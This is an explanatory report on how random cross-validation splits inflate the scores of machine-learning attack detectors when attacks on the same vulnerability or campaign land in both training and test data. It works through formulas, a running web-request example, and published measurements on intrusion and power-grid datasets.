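# Cross-validation leakage in attack detectors: how shared vulnerabilities inflate test scores

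## What does a cross-validation score say about an attack detector?

An attack detector is a model trained on labelled examples to tell attacks from harmless activity. It scores a record of activity, such as a network connection, a website request, a program's system calls, a chatbot prompt or an AI agent's action, and raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. Researchers usually test a detector on a random part of the dataset that they held out from training, and the results often look excellent. But much of the data consists of the same few attacks repeated many times. A detector trained on a thousand recordings of an attack will probably recognise the next one, so the test measures how well it recognises known attacks. Readers often take the result for a measure of how well it will find new ones.

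The confusion matters because new attacks are a large part of why people want learned detectors. Intrusion detection systems watch a network or a single machine and alert its operators. Many rely on signatures, which are rules for known attacks. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, points out that signature-based systems need prior knowledge of an attack and miss those that exploit undisclosed flaws. People hope machine learning will catch these too.

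### What the data look like

Most public datasets for intrusion detection consist of network flows. A flow summarizes one connection by its packet sizes, timing and protocol flags. CIC-IDS2017, a standard benchmark, has 2.8 million flows in 15 classes. Other datasets hold web requests, the messages that a browser or a script sends to a website. *HTTP2vec* (2021) describes CSIC 2010 as the most widely used of these. It contains 36,000 normal requests and more than 25,000 anomalous ones. *Nested Multiple Instance Learning in Modelling of HTTP network traffic* (2020) cautions that a program generated all of them from one computer, against one online shop.

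Real traffic is more lopsided. For *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018), researchers recorded three days of visits to a university's public website and got 65,582 valid requests and 1,287 attacks. (An existing rule-based firewall supplied the labels, so "attack" there means whatever the firewall rejected.)

The running example is a made-up detector with roughly those proportions. A security team trains it on 250,000 harmless web requests and 5,000 attack requests, 1,250 for each of four known vulnerabilities. Two of the vulnerabilities, one in a shop system and one in a forum program, let a visitor inject commands into the database. A third, in a file-transfer server, exposes files outside the public folder. The fourth, in a web framework, lets a stranger run code on the server.

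Requests that exploit the same vulnerability tend to look alike, because each has to reach the part of the product that contains the flaw. People who write detection rules by hand rely on this. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that turns published exploit code into detection rules, and compares those rules with ones from the security company Splunk. Of Splunk's 31 web rules for the vulnerabilities studied, 28 test only the request line, which contains little more than the requested address.

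The quantities in the example are modest compared with real attack traffic. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, monitored blocks of unused internet addresses in December 2025, just after the disclosure of a critical flaw in React, a popular web framework. Their main site recorded 735 source addresses and an average of 35,195 exploit events a day. A single source made 169,301 connections there over the month, and the repeated structure of the requests suggested that they were scripted. A dataset built from that traffic would hold about a million records of attacks on one vulnerability.

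### Ways for two attacks to be alike

A vulnerability is one specific flaw in one product. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines it as a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that someone can exploit to cause harm. The programme gives each known vulnerability an identifier, called a CVE ID. The 5,000 attack requests in the example have four CVE IDs between them.

A weakness class is a general type of flaw. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, which maintains the standard catalogue of weaknesses, describes a weakness as a condition that could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. SQL injection, which means passing commands to a database through an input field, is weakness class CWE-89, and the flaws in the shop system and the forum program both belong to it. These classes can be very large. GCVE's *CWE-89* lists 27,730 vulnerability records under SQL injection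 alone. Two attacks in the same class can therefore have a lot in common or very little.

An attack family is a set of attacks that share a method, tool or template. If someone adapts the script for the shop system to attack the forum program, the two scripts' requests may be nearly identical except for the address, even though they exploit different vulnerabilities. MITRE's closest term is "attack pattern", the common approach to exploiting a weakness.

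Network researchers use "campaign" to mean one run of an attack, such as an afternoon of password guessing against one server. A single run can leave thousands of near-identical records. Threat analysts use the word more broadly. MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns*, a public catalogue of intrusions, applies it to activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives. One campaign in the catalogue lasted from May 2021 to February 2022 and reached at least six US state government networks through several vulnerabilities.

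These levels do not nest, because one campaign can use many vulnerabilities and many campaigns can use the same vulnerability. In this report, a *cause* is whatever makes a set of records alike, whether that is a vulnerability, a tool or a single run. All records with the same cause form a *group*.

### Cross-validation, step by step

A model that memorised the labels of its training records would score perfectly on those records and be useless on any others, so the team has to test it on records it has not trained on. The usual method is k-fold cross-validation. In the example, with k = 5, the team shuffles its 255,000 requests and splits them into five equal parts, or folds, each with 1,000 attack requests and 50,000 harmless ones. Keeping the proportions equal is called stratification. The team trains a model on four folds and tests it on the fifth. It does this five times, training a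 new model and testing on a different fold each time, and reports the average score. Every request is tested exactly once, by a model that did not train on it.

The average score is a fair forecast only if the records are independent of each other and future cases come from the same source. *Cross-validation*, a manual page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, states this assumption and adds that it rarely holds in practice. When several records come from the same patient, experiment or device, the page recommends a split that keeps related records together.

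The tutorial notebook *cross validation grouping* uses 1,797 images of digits handwritten by 13 people. Shuffling the images puts each writer's digits in both the training and test data, and the scores go up. The shuffled test measures how well the model reads these 13 writers, not how well it would read someone new.

Attack records break the assumption in the same way, since one campaign generates many correlated flows. Yet Campos found that many studies of intrusion detectors use shuffled data or fixed 80/20 and 70/30 splits, often without regard to which flows belong to the same attack. Dividing data record by record, ignoring groups, is called a *random split*. Scores above 99% are common in the studies that Campos reviewed, and one reports 100% accuracy for a decision tree, a fairly simple kind of model.

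### Which score?

"Score" can mean several things, and they need not move together. Suppose that on one test fold the detector does this:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attack requests | 900 | 100 |
| 50,000 harmless requests | 500 | 49,500 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 900 of 1,400, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.75. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for each class, so 0.75 for attacks and 0.99 for harmless cases give 0.87. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each class, here 94.5%. AUROC is the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless case, and chance gives 0.5. AUROC can't be computed from the table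 because it depends on the scores themselves, not on any one threshold.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of all requests that the detector classifies correctly, is 98.8%. This is only 0.8 percentage points higher than the 98.0% that a detector would get if it never raised an alert.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), following the security researcher Axelsson, calls ignoring this the base-rate fallacy. If only one request in 100,000 were an attack, the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would produce more than a thousand false alarms for each attack it caught.

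### Two questions, one number

The team might want to know whether its detector will catch more attacks like the recorded ones, or whether it will catch an attack on a vulnerability that is absent from the data. The *seen-cause score* answers the first question, and the *unseen-cause score* answers the second. Cross-validation on a random split estimates the seen-cause score. In the example, every test fold holds about 250 requests against each of the four vulnerabilities, and the matching training data hold about 1,000 more against each, so the detector is never tested on a vulnerability it hasn't seen. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* therefore advises choosing the split to fit the deployment question, and describes random k-fold as a test of whether the model can "separate these classes".

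The seen-cause score is useful. Attacks on the React flaw first reached the telescope two days after disclosure and peaked two weeks later, so a detector trained on the first few days' traffic would still have had many attacks to catch. Even this score is slightly inflated by a random split, which puts the same sources in the training and test sets in the same proportions, whereas Singh and colleagues saw the number of sources climb throughout the month.

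Still, defenders can't collect examples of attacks on a new flaw until someone has been attacked, and the time for collecting them is shrinking. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) tracks 1,632 exploited vulnerabilities in the European Union's database. The mean time to exploitation fell from 3.9 years for vulnerabilities published in 2018 to 5 days for those published in 2026. The 5-day figure is too low because the data stop on 1 July 2026 and omit vulnerabilities from that year that are exploited later. But even a much smaller decline would leave defenders with less time to record attacks and retrain their detectors.

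Attacks on a vulnerability that is new to the detector may still resemble attacks it has seen. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) reviewed documented zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders do not yet know about, and traced the novelty to the vulnerability rather than the attackers' behaviour. This is partly because several of their sources are catalogues of vulnerabilities. If the finding holds in general, it is mildly good news for the example detector, because a fifth flaw that was also an SQL injection might well produce requests like those against the shop and the forum. The unseen-cause score could be high or low, and a random split cannot show which.

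### Why this counts as leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the prediction target that should not legitimately be available. The definition also covers data whose records are not independent, because it requires the modeller to state the goal first. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collect, sample or process the data. This relationship is absent from the cases the researchers make claims about, so the score is usually too high. For attack detectors, the practical test is whether the training data contain information that nobody would have about the cases the score is meant to cover.

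Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, and sorted it into eight types. Shared vulnerabilities fit the type in which training and test samples are not independent. Their examples of this type are tissue images from one patient, or proteins from one family, on both sides of the split. They do not count dependence as leakage if the claim concerns cases with the same dependence. The example team's score is therefore a roughly fair estimate for further attacks on the four known vulnerabilities, but it is leaky as an estimate for attacks on a fifth, because it rests on information that the team would not have.

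The error is easy to miss because no record appears twice, so a search for duplicates finds nothing, and every label is correct and used as intended. The usual checklists do not help much either. *Impact of Data Snooping on Deep Learning Models for Locating Vulnerabilities* (McCully, Hastings and Xu, 2024) reproduces one that covers choosing features on all the data, tuning on the test set, normalising before the split, ignoring time order and cherry-picking. It does not cover splitting attacks on the same vulnerability between training and test data. The paper also tests one of the listed errors deliberately, in a model that looks for flaws in compiled code. When test samples were included in training the component that turns code into numbers, the best accuracy fell from 92.5% to 92.1%. This is a single experiment, and other samples had to be dropped to make room, but it suggests that an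 error on the checklist can do less harm than one missing from it.

Leakage can remain even in a careful protocol. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) fits every preprocessing step on the training folds alone, but acknowledges that flows from the same campaign still land in both training and test folds and inflate the result.

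The choice of metric can hide the effect of the split. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested one detector under a random split and under a split that kept every network recording whole. With all features in use, attack recall was 80.6% when recordings stayed whole and 93.5% under the random split, but macro-F1 was nearly the same, at 88.4% and 88.0%. On another set of features, the random split raised recall but cut precision from 86.8% to 73.4%, so the detector caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

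## Why does a shared vulnerability raise the score?

A random split inflates the score if the training data contains attacks that exploit the same vulnerabilities as the test attacks, and if those training attacks make the test attacks easier to recognise. In most attack datasets, nearly every test attack shares a vulnerability with a training attack. How much this helps the detector varies far more, depending on the model, the features and how closely the records resemble each other.

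### The chance of a sibling

Call two records siblings if they belong to the same group, as two requests against the same vulnerability do. Now take one test request from a group of m records. In k-fold cross-validation, each of its m − 1 siblings lands in the same fold with a probability of about 1/k. The request has no sibling in the training data only if all of them land there, and the probability of that is about (1/k)^(m−1). With five folds, this gives:

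| Records in the group | Chance of no sibling in training | Average number of siblings in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.00005% | 7.2 |
| 50 | practically zero | 39.2 |

In the running example the chance is exactly zero, because a fold has room for only 1,000 of a vulnerability's 1,250 attack requests.

Adding folds makes the leakage worse. If every attack in a dataset shared its vulnerability with just one other attack, that other attack would be in the training data for 80% of test attacks with five folds and 90% with ten. Testing one record at a time would put it there for every test attack.

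### One score made of two

Let s be the share of test attacks that have at least one sibling in training. Recall over all the test attacks is then the average of the seen-cause and unseen-cause scores, weighted by the share of attacks behind each:

reported score = s × seen-cause score + (1 − s) × unseen-cause score

Under a random split, s is usually close to 1, so the unseen-cause score contributes almost nothing to the result. Under a grouped split, s is 0, so the result is the unseen-cause score alone. The inflation is the random-split result minus the grouped-split result, which equals s × (seen-cause score − unseen-cause score), with s taken from the random split.

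In an invented example, a team has 1,000 attack requests, 50 for each of 20 vulnerabilities. Its detector catches 98% of attacks on vulnerabilities it has trained on and 55% of attacks on others. A random split gives a score of 0.98 and a grouped split gives 0.55, so the random split inflates the score by 0.43. A reader who applied the 0.98 to new vulnerabilities would expect the detector to miss 20 of every 1,000 attacks, but it would miss 450.

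A dataset can cover many vulnerabilities and still have this problem, because s is based on records, not vulnerabilities. Another set of 1,000 attack requests might include 95 for each of 10 vulnerabilities and one for each of 50 more. It would cover 60 vulnerabilities, but s would be 0.95, and the same detector would score about 0.96 under a random split.

The formula is exact for scores that average over attacks, such as recall, but F1 and AUROC don't decompose as simply. The formula also counts each request as either seen or unseen, although a request with one distantly related example in training benefits less than one with 39 near-copies. A five-fold grouped split of the 20 vulnerabilities trains on only 16 at a time, while a random split trains on all 20, so the two detectors also differ somewhat in what they have learned about attacks in general.

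### How siblings help the detector

A shared vulnerability raises the score most directly when the training set contains near-copies of the test requests. Suppose a script attacks the shop system 1,250 times, changing only a product number and a few characters of the injected command, and these requests are split between the training and test sets. A flexible model, such as a large collection of decision trees, can label everything in a small region around the training requests as an attack, and the test requests will fall inside that region. The model may have learned nothing about SQL injection that would help it detect attacks on a different shop system.

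Attack tools produce near-copies, and so do researchers when they oversample, which means creating extra examples of a rare class by copying or blending real ones. If they oversample before splitting the data, the training set will contain copies or blends of test records. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* ranks this as the most common defect in the detection literature. A grouped split afterwards may not fix the problem, because a blend of two attacks can belong to two groups.

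Siblings also share features that identify the vulnerability, the target or the attacker's equipment. In web requests, this could be the path of the vulnerable page or the name of the attack tool in a header. In network flows, it could be a port or an address. Such a feature is a *shortcut*, meaning that it predicts the label in one dataset without being part of what makes something an attack. For example, the path `/shop/item` separates attacks from harmless requests very well if most visitors to that page in the training data were attackers. For a detector of prompt attacks, a stock phrase from a template could be a shortcut.

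The dataset behind *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* is an extreme case, because one machine produced 99.5% of the 680,865 attack flows in six of its seven attack categories. Three kinds of model caught 27.8% of the flows in which malware hid its messages in domain-name lookups when they used all features, but none when they used only measures of traffic behaviour, such as packet sizes and timing. The paper attributes the 27.8% to the models memorising the attacker's address, which is plausible, though the behaviour-only test also removed ports and protocol fields.

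That test held out whole recordings, but the shortcut still worked because the attacker used the same machine in every recording. A grouped split keeps a shortcut from raising the score only if the training and test groups don't share it.

Recording times can inflate the score even more. In the same dataset, each kind of attack occupies its own stretch of time. LightGBM, a widely used program that builds many decision trees in sequence, reached a macro-F1 of 92.6% on whole held-out recordings from behaviour alone, and 99.3% with raw timestamps added. A tree can combine a start time, an end time and a packet size into one rule, so it can learn when to expect attacks. A linear model gives time a single weight, so it can't pick out scattered time windows, and it scored 90.6% with or without timestamps.

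When the detector used timestamps, the random split gave 99.6%, only 0.3 points above the split by recording. A small difference between the two splits therefore does not show that a score is sound, because the same shortcut may be inflating both.

Leakage affects the choice of a detector's settings as well as its final score. Teams usually choose settings, such as how deep a detector's trees may grow, by keeping whichever do best in cross-validation. If the folds leak, these will tend to be settings that help the model memorise. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, a review for ecologists, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) warn that dependence between training and test data makes model selection favour models that are too complex.

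Leakage can also lead a team to choose a bad alert threshold. Suppose attacks on known vulnerabilities score around 0.95 and attacks on new ones around 0.6. On leaky folds, a threshold of 0.9 loses almost no recall and cuts false alarms, so the team adopts it. The detector will then miss new attacks that a threshold of 0.5 would have caught. A grouped test at the end would reveal this failure, but only after the team had chosen the threshold.

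### Harmless records have siblings too

Harmless traffic also comes in groups. The 250,000 harmless requests in the running example come from a limited number of visitors, who each view many pages, and perhaps from a monitoring program that loads the front page every minute. A random split puts parts of the same visit in both training and test data. The detector then learns what normal use looks like for these visitors on this site, so the 1% false-positive rate may underestimate the rate for other visitors or sites.

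The formula for recall also works here, with its own s for harmless records. Grouping the attacks by vulnerability doesn't change this s, because harmless requests don't exploit a vulnerability. They need their own grouping, such as by visitor or by day.

In the IoT dataset, 108 of the 126 recordings contain both attack and harmless flows, so keeping each recording entirely in the training or test set also protects some of the harmless traffic from leakage. But another 849,395 harmless flows had no recording label. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* split these separately, 80/20, so neighbouring flows could still be divided between the two sets. The false-positive rates may therefore be too low even under the stricter split.

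### Cross-validation on correlated data

Statisticians have studied the same problem in medical, geographical and ecological data, where records from one source share something that nobody measured. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, derived the gap between the cross-validated error and the true error of a model that predicts numbers. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended the result to classifiers.

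Write ŷ = 1 if the detector raises an alert and 0 if it does not, and y = 1 if the record is an attack and 0 if it is harmless. Then, on average over possible datasets:

error on new records − cross-validated error = 2 × [Cov(ŷ, y) in cross-validation − Cov(ŷ, y) on new records]

Cov is the covariance, which here measures how far alerts and true labels move together among records with the same features. Because the features are the same, any such agreement must come from information about that particular record's label in the training data. A sibling provides that information. For a new record from an unseen group, the last term is zero, so all of the covariance in cross-validation is bias.

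In an extreme case, half the groups consist of attacks, half consist of harmless records, and the only feature is the group's name. A model that memorises the label for each name makes no errors in random cross-validation, where the covariance takes its largest possible value, 0.25. For a new group, the name is useless and the covariance is 0. The formula gives a true error of 0 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as random guessing.

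Yuval and Rosset also derive corrections for recall and the false-positive rate, and the same extra covariance appears in both. Over all five folds, the detector in the running example catches 4,500 of the 5,000 attacks and raises 2,500 false alarms. Suppose leakage adds 0.005 to the covariance, a small, made-up amount. Over 255,000 requests, the correction comes to 1,275 fewer attacks caught and 1,275 more false alarms. Recall falls from 90% to 64.5%, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, and precision falls from 64% to 46%. Because attacks are rare, a leak that is small relative to all requests can be large relative to the attacks.

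The two changes are equal because the formula assumes that new records have the same mix of features as the old ones, so the detector raises the same number of alerts. Attacks on a new vulnerability break this assumption because they target different pages and carry different commands. The formula therefore accounts for the advantage the detector gained from sibling records, but not for the new attack's unfamiliar features.

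Correlation alone does not bias cross-validation. Rabinowicz and Rosset prove that it is unbiased whenever new records are related to the training data in the same way as the test fold. They criticise Roberts and colleagues for suggesting that correlated data always rule out ordinary cross-validation.

The complaint has some merit. Roberts and colleagues recommend splitting by blocks wherever the data have a dependence structure. But they also recommend it because models use irrelevant features to absorb that structure. In one of their imagined examples, a hyena's movements depend partly on its clan, and each clan lives among a different density of trees. A model without clan data will attribute some of the clan's effect to tree density. It will do well on hyenas from the same clans and may fail on others. Statistical corrections for correlated errors can miss this because tree density has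 already absorbed the correlation. A port number that stands in for a vulnerability absorbs its effect in the same way.

For a claim about new vulnerabilities, both positions lead to the same split. Roberts and colleagues warn, however, that holding out a block may remove a whole range of feature values from training, so that the test requires more extrapolation than the real task would. In their own simulations, the blocked estimates were closer to the true error, but they note that few other studies had checked.

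Yuval and Rosset keep the random split and estimate its bias by simulating many sets of labels from a fitted model of the group effects and retraining on each set. This requires a believable model of how groups shift the labels, which is rarely available for attack data. A grouped split needs only the group names.

### A measured case: attacks on a power grid

The clearest measurement of these effects comes from *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026), which mainly compares how well simulated quantum models and ordinary ones detect attacks on electricity grids. The way the data was split affected the scores far more than the kind of model did.

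Their main dataset, which Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory have made public, comes from a testbed with two generators, two power lines and four relays. It has 78,368 rows of 128 measurements each. Attacks make up 71% of the rows, and the rest are normal operation and natural disturbances. The rows are split into 15 files, each containing one unbroken run for each of nearly all 37 scenarios, which makes 553 runs averaging about 142 rows. Judging by the order of the rows, each file is a 1% sample of a longer recording, so adjacent rows are nearly identical.

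Islam and Shihavuddin first split the rows at random, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. A tuned LightGBM model using all 128 measurements reached a macro-F1 of 0.905. When they held out whole files instead and changed nothing else, the score fell to 0.594, averaged over five choices of files. Random guessing gets about 0.50. Most of the loss came from the harmless rows, because the detector labelled most of them as attacks on new files.

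Islam and Shihavuddin checked five earlier studies of this dataset. All five report accuracy or macro-F1 between 0.89 and 0.94, and all let every file supply both training and test rows. Islam and Shihavuddin did not rerun the studies, so the size of the inflation in each is unknown. They cite an independent result of similar size, a gap of 0.33 between random and event-level splits for a random forest.

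Something other than leakage could have caused the fall. The model's settings might have suited the random split, so they tuned it again on held-out files, which recovered only 0.009. The held-out files might also have been a different sort of recording, so they trained one model on the other files in the held-out group and another on the same number of rows from the training files. If the held-out files had something special in common, the model trained on them should have scored higher, but it scored 0.565 and the other scored 0.586. The held-out files therefore seem ordinary, and the detector does badly on any file it hasn't trained on.

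Under the random split, 45.8% of test rows had a near-copy in training, which Islam and Shihavuddin define as a row closer than 0.1 once every measurement is on a common scale. In 99% of those cases the near-copy came from the same file and lay within ten rows of the test row, and in 71% it was the next row. When whole files were held out, only 5.0% of test rows had a near-copy in training. These near-copies remained even though Islam and Shihavuddin had removed exact duplicates before any of these tests.

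Near-copies by this definition can't explain the whole gap. Even if the detector had classified all of those 45.8% of rows correctly, it would have needed a score of about 0.82 on the other rows to average 0.905, far above its 0.594 on new files. This estimate is rough because macro-F1 isn't a plain average over rows. So rows with somewhat more distant siblings must have gained as well.

In direct measurements, the detector's advantage fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every 2.5 rows of distance between a test row and the nearest training row. The fitted curve also predicted, to within 0.02, the scores under five other ways of splitting the data. A gap of a few rows between training and test data would have removed most of the leak.

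In a side check, they trained LightGBM on the first 60% of each run and tested it on the last 20%, so every test row came from a run the detector had trained on. It scored 0.601, barely better than on new files. By Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition, a random split is fair for more attacks from known causes only if those attacks lie as close to the training data as its test rows do. Here, even later rows from the same run were farther away. The score of 0.905 was therefore too high for known attacks as well as new ones, at least on this dataset.

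Nearly every scenario appears in every file, so holding out a file does not hold out a type of attack. The 0.594 score therefore measures detection of new recordings of familiar attacks. Attacks outside the 37 scenarios could be even harder to detect.

Some models gained much more from the leak than others. Islam and Shihavuddin measured how steeply each model's score rose with the share of test rows that had a close neighbour in training. Across five ordinary model families, the steepest slope was 27 times the shallowest, and ranking the models by slope gave nearly the same order as ranking them by random-split score. They conclude that a random split on this dataset ranks models by how well they can exploit the leak.

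A comparison of LightGBM with three newer models for tabular data supports this. Under the usual random split, LightGBM scored 0.905 and the newer models scored between 0.63 and 0.77. On held-out files, all four scored between 0.59 and 0.60. When the researchers restrained LightGBM until its random-split score matched that of one of the newer models, the drop in its score from the random split to held-out files shrank from 0.31 to 0.029.

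More data of the same kind would not have closed the gap either. Training on nine files instead of one, with the total number of rows fixed, raised the score by only 0.015. By a generous estimate, everything Islam and Shihavuddin tried could together recover between 0.08 and 0.12 of the lost 0.31.

They repeated the comparison on a laboratory gas pipeline and on two simulated power grids, with much smaller losses:

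| Data | What they held out | Loss in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Power-system testbed | Whole files | 0.311 |
| Gas pipeline | Blocks of time | 0.051 |
| Simulated grid, 14 nodes | Whole days | 0.009 |
| Simulated grid, 118 nodes | Whole days | 0.026 |

Removing duplicates cut the gas data from 274,628 rows to 38,054, so much of the repetition was gone before the split. In the simulated grids, no test row had a near-copy in training. This fits the explanation that the loss comes from near-copies, but the grids are also an easy task. The best models score above 0.99 on them, which leaves little room for a loss. The simulation also draws the injected attacks the same way every day, so testing on a new day does not test a detector on a new kind of attack.

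## How much do intrusion detectors lose when whole attacks are held out?

Detectors lose anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their performance, depending mostly on what the researchers held out. Testing on new recordings of a familiar attack often lowers the score only a little, although the power-system detectors lost 0.31 of macro-F1 that way. Testing on types of attack missing from the training data usually lowers it much more. Dataset quality matters too, because a repaired version of the best-known dataset produced very different results from the original.

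### Holding out campaigns

Campos compared random and grouped splits on network flows in two stages. In the first, Campos followed common practice and split CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, a 2015 dataset of 2.5 million flows, at random, either 70/30 or into ten shuffled folds. The models were standard ones, including a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

In the second stage, Campos trained a model on all campaigns but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every campaign. The models were a random forest and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence as LightGBM does. Campos also added two datasets in this stage, CIC-IDS2018, a larger successor to CIC-IDS2017, and CNS-IDS2017, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017.

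On CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 for telling attacks from harmless flows fell from 0.997 under the 70/30 split to 0.596 on held-out campaigns. The 0.596 came from XGBoost, which had 80% precision but 47% recall, so it missed more than half of the attacks. XGBoost was not tested under the 70/30 split. The random forest was tested both ways, and its F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.519.

| Dataset | Random forest, 70/30 split | Random forest, held-out campaigns | XGBoost, held-out campaigns |
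|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.596 |
| CNS-IDS2017 (corrected) | not run | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | not run | 0.767 | 0.580 |

The held-out figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best of four tree depths, chosen using the held-out score itself. On the corrected data and on CIC-IDS2018, the shallowest trees did best or nearly so. The random forest's recall on the corrected data was 89% with trees three levels deep and 67% with trees ten levels deep. This fits the warning that leaky folds lead teams to choose settings that help a model memorise.

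On UNSW-NB15's held-out campaigns, the random forest reached a balanced accuracy of 99.3% at telling attacks from harmless traffic, which seems to contradict the earlier results. But when it also had to name the type of attack, its balanced accuracy was only 38.2%, and XGBoost's was 25.4%. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

At least two weaknesses in the test could explain the 99.3%. Campos held out four groups in turn, but each contained every class in UNSW-NB15, so the detector had always trained on every type of attack. The attacks in the testbed are also easy to identify. Flood, Engelen and colleagues found in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* that two kinds of feature, the protocol and the time-to-live value, separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. The time-to-live value is a counter in each packet, and its starting value depends on the sender's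 operating system. Campos removed at least one feature derived from this counter, but if the raw values stayed in, the detector may have been recognising machines rather than attacks.

The 38.2% comes from a harder task, so it doesn't measure leakage either. Campos attributes it to the rarity of several classes. The labels are probably another cause. Flood and colleagues found that the three most common combinations of packet counts among UNSW-NB15's "Exploits" flows also account for 40% of its "Shellcode" and "Reconnaissance" flows. Many flows with different labels look the same, and Campos's detector mistook many "Shellcode" flows for "Exploits".

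### What the 0.596 measures

Public datasets rarely record which flows belong to which campaign, so Campos approximated some campaigns by day. In CIC-IDS2017, this makes the test stricter than its name suggests. All the denial-of-service attacks, which try to make a server unavailable, took place on one day and used five tools. Campos merged them into one class and treated each tool as a separate campaign, so a detector tested on one tool had trained only on the others. The botnet traffic and the distributed denial-of-service attack, which comes from many machines at once, each had only one campaign. If they stayed in the attack-or-harmless tests, the detector was tested on them without having trained on any attacks of their kind. The 0.596 therefore combines performance on new recordings, new tools and new types of attack.

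Besides changing the split, Campos balanced the classes in the second stage by discarding some of the harmless training data, and tuned the models. The first stage used the natural class proportions and default settings. The drop therefore can't be attributed entirely to the split, but the balancing is unlikely to have caused it. Training on fewer harmless flows usually makes a detector raise more alerts, which should increase recall, and the collapse was mainly in recall.

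The corrected data are the stronger reason for caution. CIC-IDS2017 had wrong labels and faults in the program that turned raw packets into flows. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes how researchers later repaired or rewrote the program and reran it on the original recordings. On the corrected flows, XGBoost's F1 on held-out campaigns was 0.949. Campos did not run a random split on this version, but F1 can't exceed 1, so a random split could inflate the score by at most 0.051, compared with a gap of 0.40 on the original data.

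Errors in the data therefore seem to account for much of the apparent loss, possibly through leakage. Flood and colleagues found many ordinary page requests among the flows that CIC-IDS2017 labels as SQL injection. Under a random split, near-copies of such a request, with the same wrong label, can sit in the training data. The detector then learns the mistake and is scored as correct for repeating it, but it can't gain this way on a campaign where the mistake doesn't occur. The corrected version also gives a better score because Campos kept only successful attacks in it, and a failed attack can look much like a harmless connection.

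### Training on one dataset and testing on another

CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018 come from the same institute and use largely the same attack tools. CIC-IDS2017 was recorded on a small local testbed, and CIC-IDS2018 on hundreds of machines in Amazon's cloud. Campos trained detectors on each dataset and tested them on the other, using only the features and labels the two share.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random forest F1 | XGBoost F1 |
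|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.776 | 0.381 |
| 2018 | 2017 | 0.459 | 0.274 |

The random forest did about as well on a different network as on held-out campaigns from the same one. On the 2018 data, it scored 0.776 after training on 2017 and 0.767 after training on other 2018 campaigns. On the 2017 data, it scored 0.459 after training on 2018 and 0.519 after training on other 2017 campaigns. XGBoost lost much more when tested on a different network. On the 2018 data, it had 99.6% precision but caught only 23.5% of the attacks.

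An earlier and broader experiment, *Investigating Generalized Performance of Data-Constrained Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023), measured the loss separately for each type of attack. Researchers at Ghent University trained separate detectors for each attack class in the 2018 data and tested them on the same class in CIC-IDS2017 and, for denial of service, in two related datasets. For password guessing and denial of service, the three detectors that transferred best lost less than 5% of precision and recall. For botnet traffic, the best three kept precision above 98% but lost 35% of recall. For web attacks and infiltration, precision collapsed.

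These are best-case results because the researchers picked the three detectors after seeing how they did on the new data, which a security team can't do with attacks that haven't happened yet. Performance was erratic across all the models they tried, and a good score on the 2018 data did not predict a good one elsewhere. Even so, the ordering makes sense, because a flood of traffic or thousands of login attempts leaves a similar trace in packet counts and timing on any network. A web attack is mostly in the contents of the request, which flow records leave out.

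### More attacks caught, same macro-F1

In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, the random split raised attack recall by 13 points and left macro-F1 almost unchanged. The result was similar after the researchers removed the machines' addresses from the features. The random split then raised LightGBM's recall by 14 points, from 79.7% to 93.7%, and macro-F1 again barely changed.

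It is possible to work out roughly what happened from the recall, the macro-F1 and the share of attacks in the data. Suppose the test contains 100,000 flows, of which 20,510 are attacks, the proportion in the whole dataset. For the detector without addresses, the published scores then imply about these counts:

| | Attacks caught | False alarms | F1 for attacks | F1 for harmless flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
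| Whole recordings held out | 16,300 | 3,500 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Random split | 19,200 | 7,300 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

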